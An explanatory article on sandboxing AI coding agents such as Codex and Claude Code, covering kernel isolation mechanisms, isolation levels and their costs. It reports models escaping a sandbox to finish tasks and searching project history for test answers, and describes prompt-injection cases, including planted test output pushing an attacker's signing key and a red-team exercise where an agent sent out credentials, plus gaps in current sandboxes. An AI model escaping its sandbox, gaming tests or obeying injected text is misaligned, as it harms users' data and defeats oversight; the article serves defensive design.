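# Sandboxing AI coding agents: restricting what an agent can do, limiting damage and setting trust boundaries

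## What is a coding agent, and what does it mean to sandbox one?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop and does software work by reading and editing files, running commands and using the network. Someone types a request in plain English, and the agent carries it out, often over dozens of steps that nobody reviews one by one. Two well-known examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can run on a developer's own computer, which usually also holds private documents, passwords and the keys to other machines. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach, whatever the program tries. Sandboxing a coding agent means running it, or at least its commands, in such an environment, so that the agent can do only limited harm if it makes a mistake, is manipulated or misbehaves.

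### One request through the loop

Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. A test is a short program that checks whether another piece of code gives the right result. In the first turn, the model requests the project's test command, and software on the developer's machine runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second turn, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it edits auth.ts and has the tests run again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix to the user without requesting another tool, so the loop ends.

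The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot run anything on the computer itself. As Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent*, a model that "uses a tool" only proposes a tool call, which other software must execute. Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle at OpenAI in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program sends a prompt to the model, runs any tool call that comes back, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. It can run hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

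That surrounding software is called the scaffolding or, in many sources, the harness. It gives the model its tools, context, memory and work loop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven such systems. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness and treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python, and its only safety controls are caps on cost and on the number of steps. A loop can therefore be complete, and good enough to fix the test, with almost no restriction on what a proposed command may do.

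### Authority the task never needed

When a developer types a command, the operating system starts a program with the developer's own permissions. It does the same when the scaffolding starts the program on the model's behalf. The operating system records which account the program runs under, but not that the job was to fix one test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent can run in the terminal as "Any command you could run". Wiesen of OpenAI writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs with a real user's permissions by default and can do everything that user can do.

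So the command that runs the tests can also open the SSH keys that log the developer in to remote servers, or a folder of tax records. Security researchers call this ambient authority. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses the term to describe add-on packages that run locally and so gain access to the user's configuration files, cloud credentials and network connection, with no separate authorisation for any of them. Secrets are also often stored in environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to each program it starts. In the coding-agent scenario in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), every shell command receives those secrets automatically, so a command can send them elsewhere without exploiting a software flaw.

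An agent's blast radius is the most damage that one failure or compromise of the agent could do. For the failing test, the agent needs only one project folder and one command, but its blast radius includes everything the developer's account can reach, even remote systems that accept the developer's keys. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain ability and access. The company now routinely gives its agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier.

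### When the test output contains instructions

Each command's output goes back into the model's prompt, so other people can use that output to influence the agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a case that also starts with failing tests. An attacker has planted a file in the project, and when the tests run, it prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the build needs the new one. The attacker knows the new key, so if the agent puts it into the source code and the change is accepted, the attacker can forge login tokens. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in what the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The developer's request and the planted notice both reach the model as text through the same channel, and the model has no reliable way to tell an instruction from data that looks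 like one.

The planted notice has crossed a trust boundary, a line across which data, instructions or authority pass between parties trusted to different degrees. Bouras and colleagues trust the user's request, the developer-configured system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the user's private settings. They treat file contents, command output and any settings file that a project contributor can change as untrusted. Because the model reads both kinds of input, they treat every tool call it makes as an untrusted request, even one that looks sensible.

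In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) reach the same position by comparing an agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the software that runs its tools corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides what each program may do. They also point out that security rules written into an agent's instruction files are not enforced, since only the model applies them and later text can override them. Their case study covers general-purpose assistants rather than coding agents, but this point applies to both because both take written instructions in the same way.

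### What changes inside a sandbox

A sandbox imposes limits that the model's text cannot alter. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, is a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". The idea is much older than coding agents, and another definition in the entry, from 2000, gives the Java applet as its example. In Wiesen's description of Codex, the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, which also apply to every program the command starts. This inheritance matters for the failing test because a test command runs the project's own code, so it mostly executes code that neither the developer nor the model wrote during the session.

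By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, write only inside the project folder, and make no internet connection unless the user turns one on. An agent with these limits can still fix the test, because running the tests and editing auth.ts are both allowed. Hostile code in the project could read an SSH key but could not send it anywhere. The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic notes about its own sandbox that a compromised agent could send out the keys if the network were open, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if the file system were open.

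An agent described as sandboxed can still have tools that run outside the sandbox. Bolin specifies that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the dangers into three kinds:

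- **User misuse.** The user directs the agent to do something harmful, from malice or from carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it.
- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It expects abler models to make fewer plain errors but to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.
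- **External attackers.** Someone outside works through the files, tools or network that the agent uses, by prompt injection or by conventional attacks on the software around the model.

A user, an inventive model and an attacker may have very different motives, but in every case the operating system receives a program's request to open a file or a connection. The sandbox checks that request against a fixed rule, whatever the reason for it, so the rule works even if nobody has diagnosed the cause. In Anthropic's example, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, regardless of which of the three is behind the attempt.

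An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how hard the diagnosis can be. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions, one of which sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences judge actions by what the user wants, and because the user had supplied the attacker's instruction, they had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such a case, namely a block on the outbound connection and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. Such limits would have stopped the attack even though it straddles two of the company's categories. The exercise tested a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often such tricks succeed in general.

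Because a sandbox ignores motive, it can't block a harmful edit if the agent is allowed to make edits of that kind. The forged signing key, for example, belongs in an ordinary source file inside the project. An agent that repairs code has to be able to edit source files, so a sandbox that permits writing anywhere in the project also permits the backdoor. Bouras and colleagues addressed this with CapScope, a system that divides authority further among sub-agents. One sub-agent runs the tests and reads the output but cannot edit source code, while another does the editing. They tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks, with planted text in five different places. The attacker's action succeeded in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under each of three arrangements that divided authority less finely. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the other arrangements.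 Five tasks make a small sample. CapScope is also a check inside the scaffolding, and its designers still want a sandbox around the commands, since a permitted test command can run hostile project code.

### Principles from 1975

This reasoning predates language models. Designers of computers shared by several people had to stop one person's program from reaching another person's data. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for doing so, three of which underlie agent sandboxing.

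Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when there is no attacker. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that permission to fix a failing test should not give an agent write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from four other countries, calls strict adherence to the principle critical because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The principle is hard to apply to a coding agent because the agent picks its tools as it goes. Wiesen rejected Windows' native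 app sandbox for Codex for this reason, since that sandbox suits programs whose needs are known beforehand.

Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until a rule grants it. For an agent, this means an allowlist, a list of what is permitted, with everything else blocked, so the agent can't access a folder nobody thought about. If a rule is too strict, the test run stops and someone notices within minutes, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden things can go unnoticed until something that should have been blocked gets through. Codex applies fail-safe defaults to writing and network access but leaves reading largely open.

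Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. For an agent, that means checking each command, each program the command starts and each connection at the moment of use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker who gets in later can use an approval that should no longer be valid. Tools that run outside the sandbox, such as those added to Codex, leave another gap unless they have their own checks.

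All three principles concern what a program can reach, not how well it works. If the agent edits the wrong function and the test still fails, it has done bad work within its limits. But if the test passes and a key leaves the machine during the run through a network boundary meant to prevent that, the sandbox has failed, even though the developer has the fix. Sandboxing therefore raises three separate questions: which abilities a sandbox removes from an agent, how this restriction differs from the scaffolding that makes the agent competent, and how a sandbox's failures differ from an agent's bad work.

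## How does a sandbox take abilities away from an agent?

A program must make a system call to open a file, contact a server, start another program or get more memory. A system call is a request to the operating system's kernel, which either carries it out or returns an error. Sandboxes for coding agents restrict these requests. The scaffolding sets limits on a command before it starts, and the kernel applies them to every request the command makes. These limits are subtractive restrictions because they remove an ability, whereas instructions and training only make the model less likely to use it.

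A sandbox can take away an agent's access to files, the network and computing resources such as memory, as well as its ability to see or influence other running programs. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. These sandboxes use much the same parts of the operating system but differ in what they restrict by default and which of the agent's tools they cover.

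### The building blocks

Most agent sandboxes on Linux combine several kernel features. One is namespaces, which give a process (a running program) its own version of some part of the system. A process in a separate network namespace has its own set of network connections, which can be empty. A process in a separate process namespace can list only the programs running inside the sandbox. A mount namespace gives a process its own set of folders, in which parts of the disk can be read-only or left out. Bubblewrap is a small tool that sets up such namespaces and starts a command inside them, without needing administrator rights.

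Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, restricts what a process may do with folders while leaving them where they are. The process gives the kernel a list of the access it will still need, and the kernel then refuses the rest. Landlock started with rules for files and later added rules for network ports and signals between processes, as Wang and Zheng explain in *Sandlock* (2026), a paper about a sandbox that relies heavily on Landlock.

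Seccomp filters system calls by type. For example, a filter can stop a process from opening any network connection. But it can check only the numbers passed with a call, not the text of a file name, so it can't allow access to a harmless file while blocking a secret one. Sandboxes therefore use seccomp alongside bubblewrap or Landlock.

On macOS, a built-in framework called Seatbelt enforces most of these restrictions. A command starts with a profile, which is a list of rules about files, network connections and messages to other programs. The kernel checks each of the command's requests against these rules. Containers and virtual machines are heavier alternatives on any of these systems.

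### Four limits and their error messages

Agent sandboxes usually let an agent read most files but write to only a few places. If bubblewrap has mounted a folder read-only, a command that tries to change a file there fails with the error "Read-only file system". Under Seatbelt, the same attempt fails with "Operation not permitted". The scaffolding passes the error to the model as command output, so the model gets information about the limit the same way it gets the result of a failing test.

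Egress control limits outbound network connections. Its strictest form is a network namespace with no connection to the outside, where a command gets "Network is unreachable" or can't look up the server's name. A looser form allows connections only to a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards requests to hosts on an allowlist and answers all others with 403, the standard web code for "forbidden". Some tools, including most database drivers, ignore the proxy settings and can't connect even to an allowed host. Their errors look just like those from a broken internet connection, so the model may try to fix a fault that doesn't exist. When the proxy blocks a request, Claude Code adds the host's name to the command's output so that the model can tell what happened.

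Unless a sandbox isolates processes, a command could shut down the developer's other programs or, on Linux, read passwords from their environment variables. A separate process namespace hides those programs from the command, and an attempt to stop one returns "No such process". Programs can also influence each other through messages, many of which pass through Unix sockets (local communication channels) on Linux. Claude Code can block these sockets with a seccomp filter, which some users have to install separately. On macOS, its sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another, and the blocked command fails with error −600.

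A sandbox needs to limit computing resources because a command can freeze a laptop without touching a forbidden file. Linux usually does this with control groups, which cap the memory and processor time of a set of processes. Wang and Zheng's sandbox sets limits without control groups. If a command tries to start too many processes, it gets a "try again later" error. If it requests too much memory, its supervisor program shuts it down. A cap on processor time slows the command without producing an error. The local sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code restrict file and network access but don't cap memory or processor time, so a runaway test can still slow down the whole machine.

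### Why child processes must inherit the limits

When an agent runs a project's tests, the package manager starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner, and the test runner may start several workers. If the limits applied only to the first process, a command could escape them by starting another program. So the kernel copies each process's limits to its children, and no process can remove its own limits. On Linux, Codex also sets a kernel flag that stops a command from gaining extra rights by launching a program that normally runs as the administrator.

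Programs that were already running don't inherit the sandbox's restrictions. Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, is the standard example. The docker command only sends requests to a background service, which has wide powers over the machine and isn't a child of the sandboxed command. Anthropic warns that access to this service's socket amounts to access to the host system. Docker commands fail inside the Claude Code sandbox, and users who need them have to exempt them from it.

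Inheritance also doesn't cover code that runs outside the sandbox. A sandboxed command can write a script that the developer or the agent's own scaffolding later runs with full rights. Both Codex and Claude Code therefore keep some files read-only, even inside the agent's working folder.

### Codex CLI

Of the eleven coding agents that they compared, Barbaste and colleagues list Codex as the fullest implementation of safety controls, with policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for three operating systems. The command-line version, Codex CLI, sandboxes commands by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three modes:

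- **read-only**: Codex can look at files but needs approval to edit them.
- **workspace-write**: Codex can also edit files and run commands in the workspace, which consists of the project folder and temporary folders.
- **danger-full-access**: Codex runs without a sandbox.

At launch, Codex recommends workspace-write for a folder under version control, where the user can undo changes, and read-only for any other folder.

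On Linux, Codex builds the workspace-write sandbox in layers, which OpenAI's developers describe in *linux sandbox*, a file in the Codex source code. Bubblewrap first mounts the entire disk read-only, then places the writable folders on top, and finally covers certain subfolders of these with read-only versions. The order matters because each layer hides the one beneath it. An earlier version of *linux sandbox* adds that the sandbox also stops commands from getting around the rule by creating a protected folder that doesn't exist yet.

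The protected folders are .git, .codex and .agents. The .git folder holds the project's history, but it can also hold hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. If an agent planted a hook there, the hook would later run with the developer's full rights. The .codex folder can hold settings for Codex itself. Protecting the whole .git folder also stops the agent from saving changes to the project's history unless it leaves the sandbox, because saving them writes to that folder.

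Network access is off by default in Codex. If the user turns it on, commands can connect directly to any destination unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature that restricts them to an allowlist. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a stricter policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

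Newer permission profiles, still in beta in July 2026, can narrow the broad read access that commands have by default. A profile can make every file ending in .env unreadable, where developers often keep passwords. It can also hide the entire disk except for the project and a minimal set of tools. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the sandbox on Linux and Windows may need a list of the matching files before it starts, and a setting limits how many folders deep the search for them goes. A password file below that depth could stay readable.

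MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools and web search fall outside these profiles and have their own controls. Web search works even when commands have no network access. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the risk of prompt injection from live pages, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Users can put some of these outside programs under the same limits, for example by running an MCP server through the "codex sandbox" command (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*).

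Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits. On some Linux machines it falls back on Landlock, but only for simple rules. A Landlock rule grants access to a folder and everything in it, so it can't make a folder read-only inside a writable one. Codex uses bubblewrap for those cases. Codex has also come to rely more on the sandbox alone. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI retired an approval policy that asked the user about every command that changed something, even if the sandbox already restricted it.

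### Claude Code

The Claude Code sandbox is off by default, and as of December 2026 it runs on Windows only through Microsoft's Linux subsystem. When it is on, shell commands run inside bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. They can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. They can read almost everything on the computer, including files with passwords and keys, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide.

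Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code protects a different set of files than OpenAI's sandbox for Codex. Inside .git, it blocks changes only to the hooks and the configuration, so an agent can still save its work to the project's history. Outside .git, it protects more files than Codex does, including shell startup scripts, the settings of some code editors, and the files from which Claude Code loads its own settings, hooks and MCP servers. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit those files could grant itself more permissions, or add a program that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox.

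A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a network namespace without any outside connection, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed command can't alter it or shut it down. Its allowlist starts empty, and by default the user decides whether to allow a new host when a command first needs it. The proxy also refuses most names that lead back to the machine or to the address where cloud computers can request their own credentials. By default it checks only the hostname and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so data could still leave through an allowed domain.

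Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. So a sandbox rule that hides the SSH folder stops a shell command from reading the keys, but the built-in Read tool can still open them unless a permission rule forbids it too. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox program.

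Commands can run outside the sandbox in two other ways. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the model can request to run it again without them. The user usually has to approve this, but in the mode that skips permission checks, the command runs again without a prompt. And if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. This can happen on recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, which block bubblewrap until an administrator changes a setting. Users and administrators can prevent both. Still, running commands when the sandbox can't start violates the principle of fail-safe defaults, and other vendors have chosen differently. The sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app is also off by default, but once a user turns it on, the shell returns an error if the operating system can't enforce the limits (GitHub, 2026).

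### Why file limits and network limits need each other

In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, Dworken and Weller-Davies argue that file limits and network limits are each of little use without the other. File limits need network limits because, as the previous section described, an open network lets hostile code send away any key it can read. Explaining why network limits need file limits takes more steps.

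If a sandbox restricts the network but not files, hostile code in a package can't send anything while it runs. But it can change a shell startup script, replace a program the developer uses, or edit Claude Code's settings. When one of those files next takes effect, the attacker's code runs with more access, possibly outside the sandbox, where the network limit doesn't apply. Anthropic notes that a company can't solve this by locking the allowlist centrally, because the lock covers only commands inside the sandbox.

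The post reports no experiment on either case, but both follow from what the sandbox permits. By default, commands can read nearly any file, so the network limit is almost the only barrier to secrets leaving the machine, while the file limit mainly prevents lasting changes. Blocking reads of the credential files adds a second barrier against theft. Each exception also needs checking against the other limit, because one writable folder that holds programs, or one exempted command, can undo a careful network rule.

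Anthropic went further in the post and promised that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". It has since become more cautious, and its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

### One package installation and test run

Suppose the repair of auth.ts, the example from the previous section, needs a new package from the public registry of npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript. The agent installs the package and runs the tests on a Linux laptop. In Claude Code, the user has turned on the sandbox and allows the registry when prompted. In Codex, the user has turned on network access and the proxy, and has allowed only the registry. With the default Codex settings, the installation would stop at its first connection, and Codex would ask for approval. Hostile code in the package performs some of the steps below. Under their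 published rules, both products produce the same results.

| Attempted access | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| npm reads the project's list of packages | Allowed | Commands can read the project |
| npm reads its settings in the home folder, which may contain a password for the registry | Allowed | Commands can read most of the disk |
| npm connects to the registry | Allowed | The host is on the allowlist |
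| npm saves a copy of the download in its cache in the home folder | Refused | The cache is outside the writable folders; the user can add it or move it |
| npm writes the package into the project | Allowed | The project is writable |
| npm starts a script that came with the package | Allowed | The script inherits the limits |
| The script reads an SSH key | Allowed | No default rule hides the key |
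| The script connects to an unknown server | Refused, unless the user approves the host | The host isn't on the allowlist |
| The script adds a git hook | Refused | Hooks are read-only |
| The tests read auth.ts and write temporary files | Allowed | Both locations are open to commands |
| A test connects to a database that is already running on the laptop | Refused | Local services are off limits by default |
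| A test tries to stop the developer's editor | Refused | The editor is outside the process namespace |
| A test uses up the laptop's memory | Allowed | Neither product caps memory |
| A test changes the project's build script | Allowed | The build script is an ordinary project file |

Two of the refusals, for the cache and the database, block legitimate work, so users will want to fix them. Making the cache folder writable adds one permission, but letting the whole installation run outside the sandbox, which both products offer, would remove every refusal in the table that applies to the installation, including those for the package's own script. The changed build script remains dangerous even if the user makes no exceptions, because the developer may later run it outside the sandbox.

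The installation also needs more access than the tests, because it has to reach the registry and they usually don't need the internet. But when a Claude Code user approves a host, the approval normally lasts for the rest of the session, so the tests can still reach that host. In auto mode, where a second model reviews commands in place of the user, Claude Code can instead open a host for a single command. Codex cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's servers, installs packages with network access, then removes the secrets the user supplied for setup and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts.

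### Limits that change during a task

Wang and Zheng use the same example, an installation followed by tests, to argue that a fixed set of rules suits coding agents poorly. No one knows before the task starts which commands the model will choose, and a rule loose enough for the installation is too loose for the tests. Their Linux sandbox, Sandlock, can tighten its limits while a command is running.

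Sandlock splits enforcement between the kernel and a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. Some rules, such as which folders a command may write to, don't depend on what the command does. Sandlock passes these to Landlock or seccomp at the start, and the kernel enforces them alone. Other decisions depend on details known only while the command runs, such as the address of a connection. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and hands it to the supervisor. The command can't start until the supervisor is ready, so none of its code runs without limits. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

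The pause creates an old security problem, because another part of the program could swap in a different address after the supervisor approves the first one and before the kernel uses it. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself. Before it inspects the arguments of a new program, it freezes every process that could change them. It also looks up the allowed host names only once, at the start, so an attacker can't redirect a name to a different server later.

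Developers can attach a function that runs whenever selected events occur. For example, it could check for the test runner's name and cut off network access once that program starts. Hostile code can rename a program, so Wang and Zheng use a name match only as a signal to apply tighter limits, and rely on those limits for protection. They also let developers save file changes in a separate layer, inspect them and then keep or discard them. Developers can split a task into stages with different limits, so that one stage reads private data without network access and another has network access without the data. However, a compromised stage can still send misleading content to the next.

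Wang and Zheng assume that the sandboxed process may run code influenced by an attacker or read data an attacker controls, and that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's scaffolding can be trusted. Their threat model excludes flaws in the kernel, side channels (leaks through indirect clues such as timing), attackers who already have special rights on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's shared resources. Sandlock's memory limit counts the memory that a program requests through certain system calls. This is enough to stop a buggy test but not a determined attacker, against whom Wang and Zheng consider control groups stronger. For computers that run hostile code from several customers, they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

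They measured Sandlock's overhead on a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, for a total of about 6, while Docker took roughly 44 times as long. This difference adds up when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute. Redis, a database server, handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without any sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its speed without a sandbox. Rules about specific hosts add more delay because each message goes through the supervisor. The time for a small message and its reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still negligible next to a call to a language model.

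Wang and Zheng report no timing for writing thousands of small files, the case that matters most for a package installation. Sandlock's default method of keeping changes separate sends each of those file operations through the supervisor. They also ran only ten security checks, which tested whether Sandlock allowed or refused an action as its rules required. All ten passed, which confirms that the rules work as written, but nobody in the test tried to break out of the sandbox.

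## How strong should the isolation be?

The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code rely on the computer's kernel to enforce their limits, so a flaw in that kernel could let a hostile command bypass every rule. Stronger isolation reduces what the agent's code shares with the host, the machine it runs on. A sandbox can run the code directly on the host's kernel, put a second kernel between the code and the host's kernel, run the code in a virtual machine, or move it to another computer. Each step makes escape harder but can make the sandbox slower to start, slower to run or less convenient to use.

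### What must break for the code to get out

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it behind namespaces, seccomp filters and control groups. The program still uses the host's kernel, as it does in the lighter process sandboxes. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that one kernel flaw is therefore enough for an escape. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, list seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let programs escape from containers. One of them, Dirty Pipe, was a Linux bug that let an ordinary user change data they were only allowed to read. Another, Leaky Vessels, was in runc, the program that Docker uses to start containers. A wrong setting can also let a program escape, even without a software flaw. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which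 capable models found and exploited known kinds of container weakness, including wrong settings.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When the sandboxed program makes a system call, the Sentry handles it. If the program requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table of its own and makes no call to the host. Some requests do need the host, and for these the Sentry makes its own calls from a small permitted set. According to the documentation of gVisor, an attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. Anjali and Swift (2025), in *Locked In, Leaked Out*, still class the kernel as shared under gVisor, because the Sentry depends on it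 for resources.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. Hostile code can become administrator inside it, or crash its kernel, without affecting the host. To get out, the code has to exploit either the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) or one of the machine's virtual devices. A microVM such as Firecracker has only a few of these devices, so there is less to attack. Moore and Zenla note that Firecracker and Kata Containers, a similar system, use KVM, a hypervisor that is part of the host's Linux kernel, so the boundary still depends partly on Linux. Side channels also remain open under both gVisor and virtual machines, because the code shares a processor with the host.

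Code on a separate physical machine shares nothing with the developer's laptop, so it can reach the laptop only through the network, using a stolen login or a vulnerable service, or through files that the developer brings back and runs. However, a "remote" sandbox is often a rented share of a larger computer. E2B, a hosting service for agents, runs its sandboxes in Firecracker microVMs (Ghosh, 2026, *Tracekit Box*). The microVM protects the service's other customers, since running the code remotely already protects the developer's laptop.

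Even the strongest of these boundaries doesn't restrict what the agent does with access it legitimately has.

### What stronger isolation costs

Published start-up times disagree, mainly because they measure different things. Wang and Zheng list roughly 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. By those figures, a microVM such as Firecracker starts faster than a container. Moore and Zenla timed the whole start-up on one machine, until a container was running, and found a different order, with Docker at 572 milliseconds, gVisor at 684, Kata at 1,913 and Firecracker at 2,422. They explain that the usual Firecracker figure covers only booting the virtual machine. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing product, so their figures for rivals call for some caution, although one version of Edera was the slowest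 in their table, at 2,517 milliseconds.

A coding agent can limit this overhead to once per session by running all its commands in the same sandbox. After that, the slowdown depends on the work. In Moore and Zenla's test of pure calculation, Docker, gVisor and Kata were within 1% of each other. Firecracker ran at half their speed, probably because it made poor use of the processors assigned to it. In a web-server test, which makes many system calls, gVisor took about 15 times as long as Docker. Kata and Firecracker were faster than Docker on the system calls that Moore and Zenla tested, since a virtual machine's own kernel can handle them. gVisor's *Production guide* also warns that programs that use the disk or network heavily slow down, while those that mostly calculate hardly do.

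*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, treats gVisor's overhead as acceptable. It reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads, while a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That reasoning fits coding agents less well, because a package installation or a large build can read and write thousands of files between two responses. Moore and Zenla also timed a build of the Linux kernel, which is closer to a coding agent's work. gVisor and Kata were both much slower than Docker in that test, while Edera was 5% slower than Docker, 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata.

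Much of the delay with remote sandboxes comes from moving software onto the machine. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image, the set of files it runs from, was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack three Python packages. When they instead restored a snapshot of memory with one package already loaded, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Services can also keep a pool of sandboxes running in advance, but they can't predict every package an agent will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they studied, the agent loaded new packages after its first turn.

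| Isolation | What must break | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, or a rule with a gap | 6–30 ms |
| Container | The host's kernel, the container software or a setting | 0.3–0.6 s |
| gVisor | The Sentry and the host's kernel | 0.2–0.7 s |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor or a virtual device | 0.1 s for the boot alone, about 2 s in full |
| Remote sandbox | A login, a network service or the review of returned files, plus the provider's own boundary | 0.3 s from a snapshot, 17 s with a large download |

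Some software doesn't work at the stronger levels. Under gVisor, programs can't use Linux features that the Sentry lacks. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* supports only some graphics processor models under gVisor and none in microVMs. An agent in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac can't test native Mac applications.

### Three products at Anthropic

Anthropic uses gVisor for claude.ai, an operating-system sandbox for Claude Code, and a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work.

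Claude.ai runs Claude's code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The isolation protects Anthropic's own systems and isolates customers from one another, since the user's computer is not at risk. The agent can do little damage, but it is also of little use for software work because it has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's files.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, containment should reflect how much meaningful oversight a user can provide. Claude Code needs access to the developer's files, shell and network. Anthropic relies on a lighter sandbox for it and on the user, who can read shell commands and understands what a deletion command does. A typical Cowork user can't be expected to judge such a command, so Anthropic wants Cowork to have a boundary that is always on and doesn't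 depend on the user to approve exceptions.

The rule explains the difference between Claude Code and Cowork well but covers only part of the problem. For claude.ai, the number of customers on shared servers matters more than anyone's ability to read commands. Expertise also gives limited protection. In Anthropic's exercise with the disguised setup instructions, an employee started the agent that sent out the credentials. A developer's laptop may also hold keys to a company's live systems, so the expert user may need the stronger boundary because the possible damage is greater.

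### Why Cowork's agent loop left the virtual machine

Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, using Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The machine had its own Linux kernel, files and list of processes. It could access only two folders on the host, the one the user had selected and the .claude folder with Claude's settings. Credentials stayed in the host's keychain. Users could make a shared folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions.

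Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, which Anthropic saw as a security advantage. A persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can get Claude Code to run a command outside its sandbox, but Cowork had no process outside the virtual machine that could grant such an exception.

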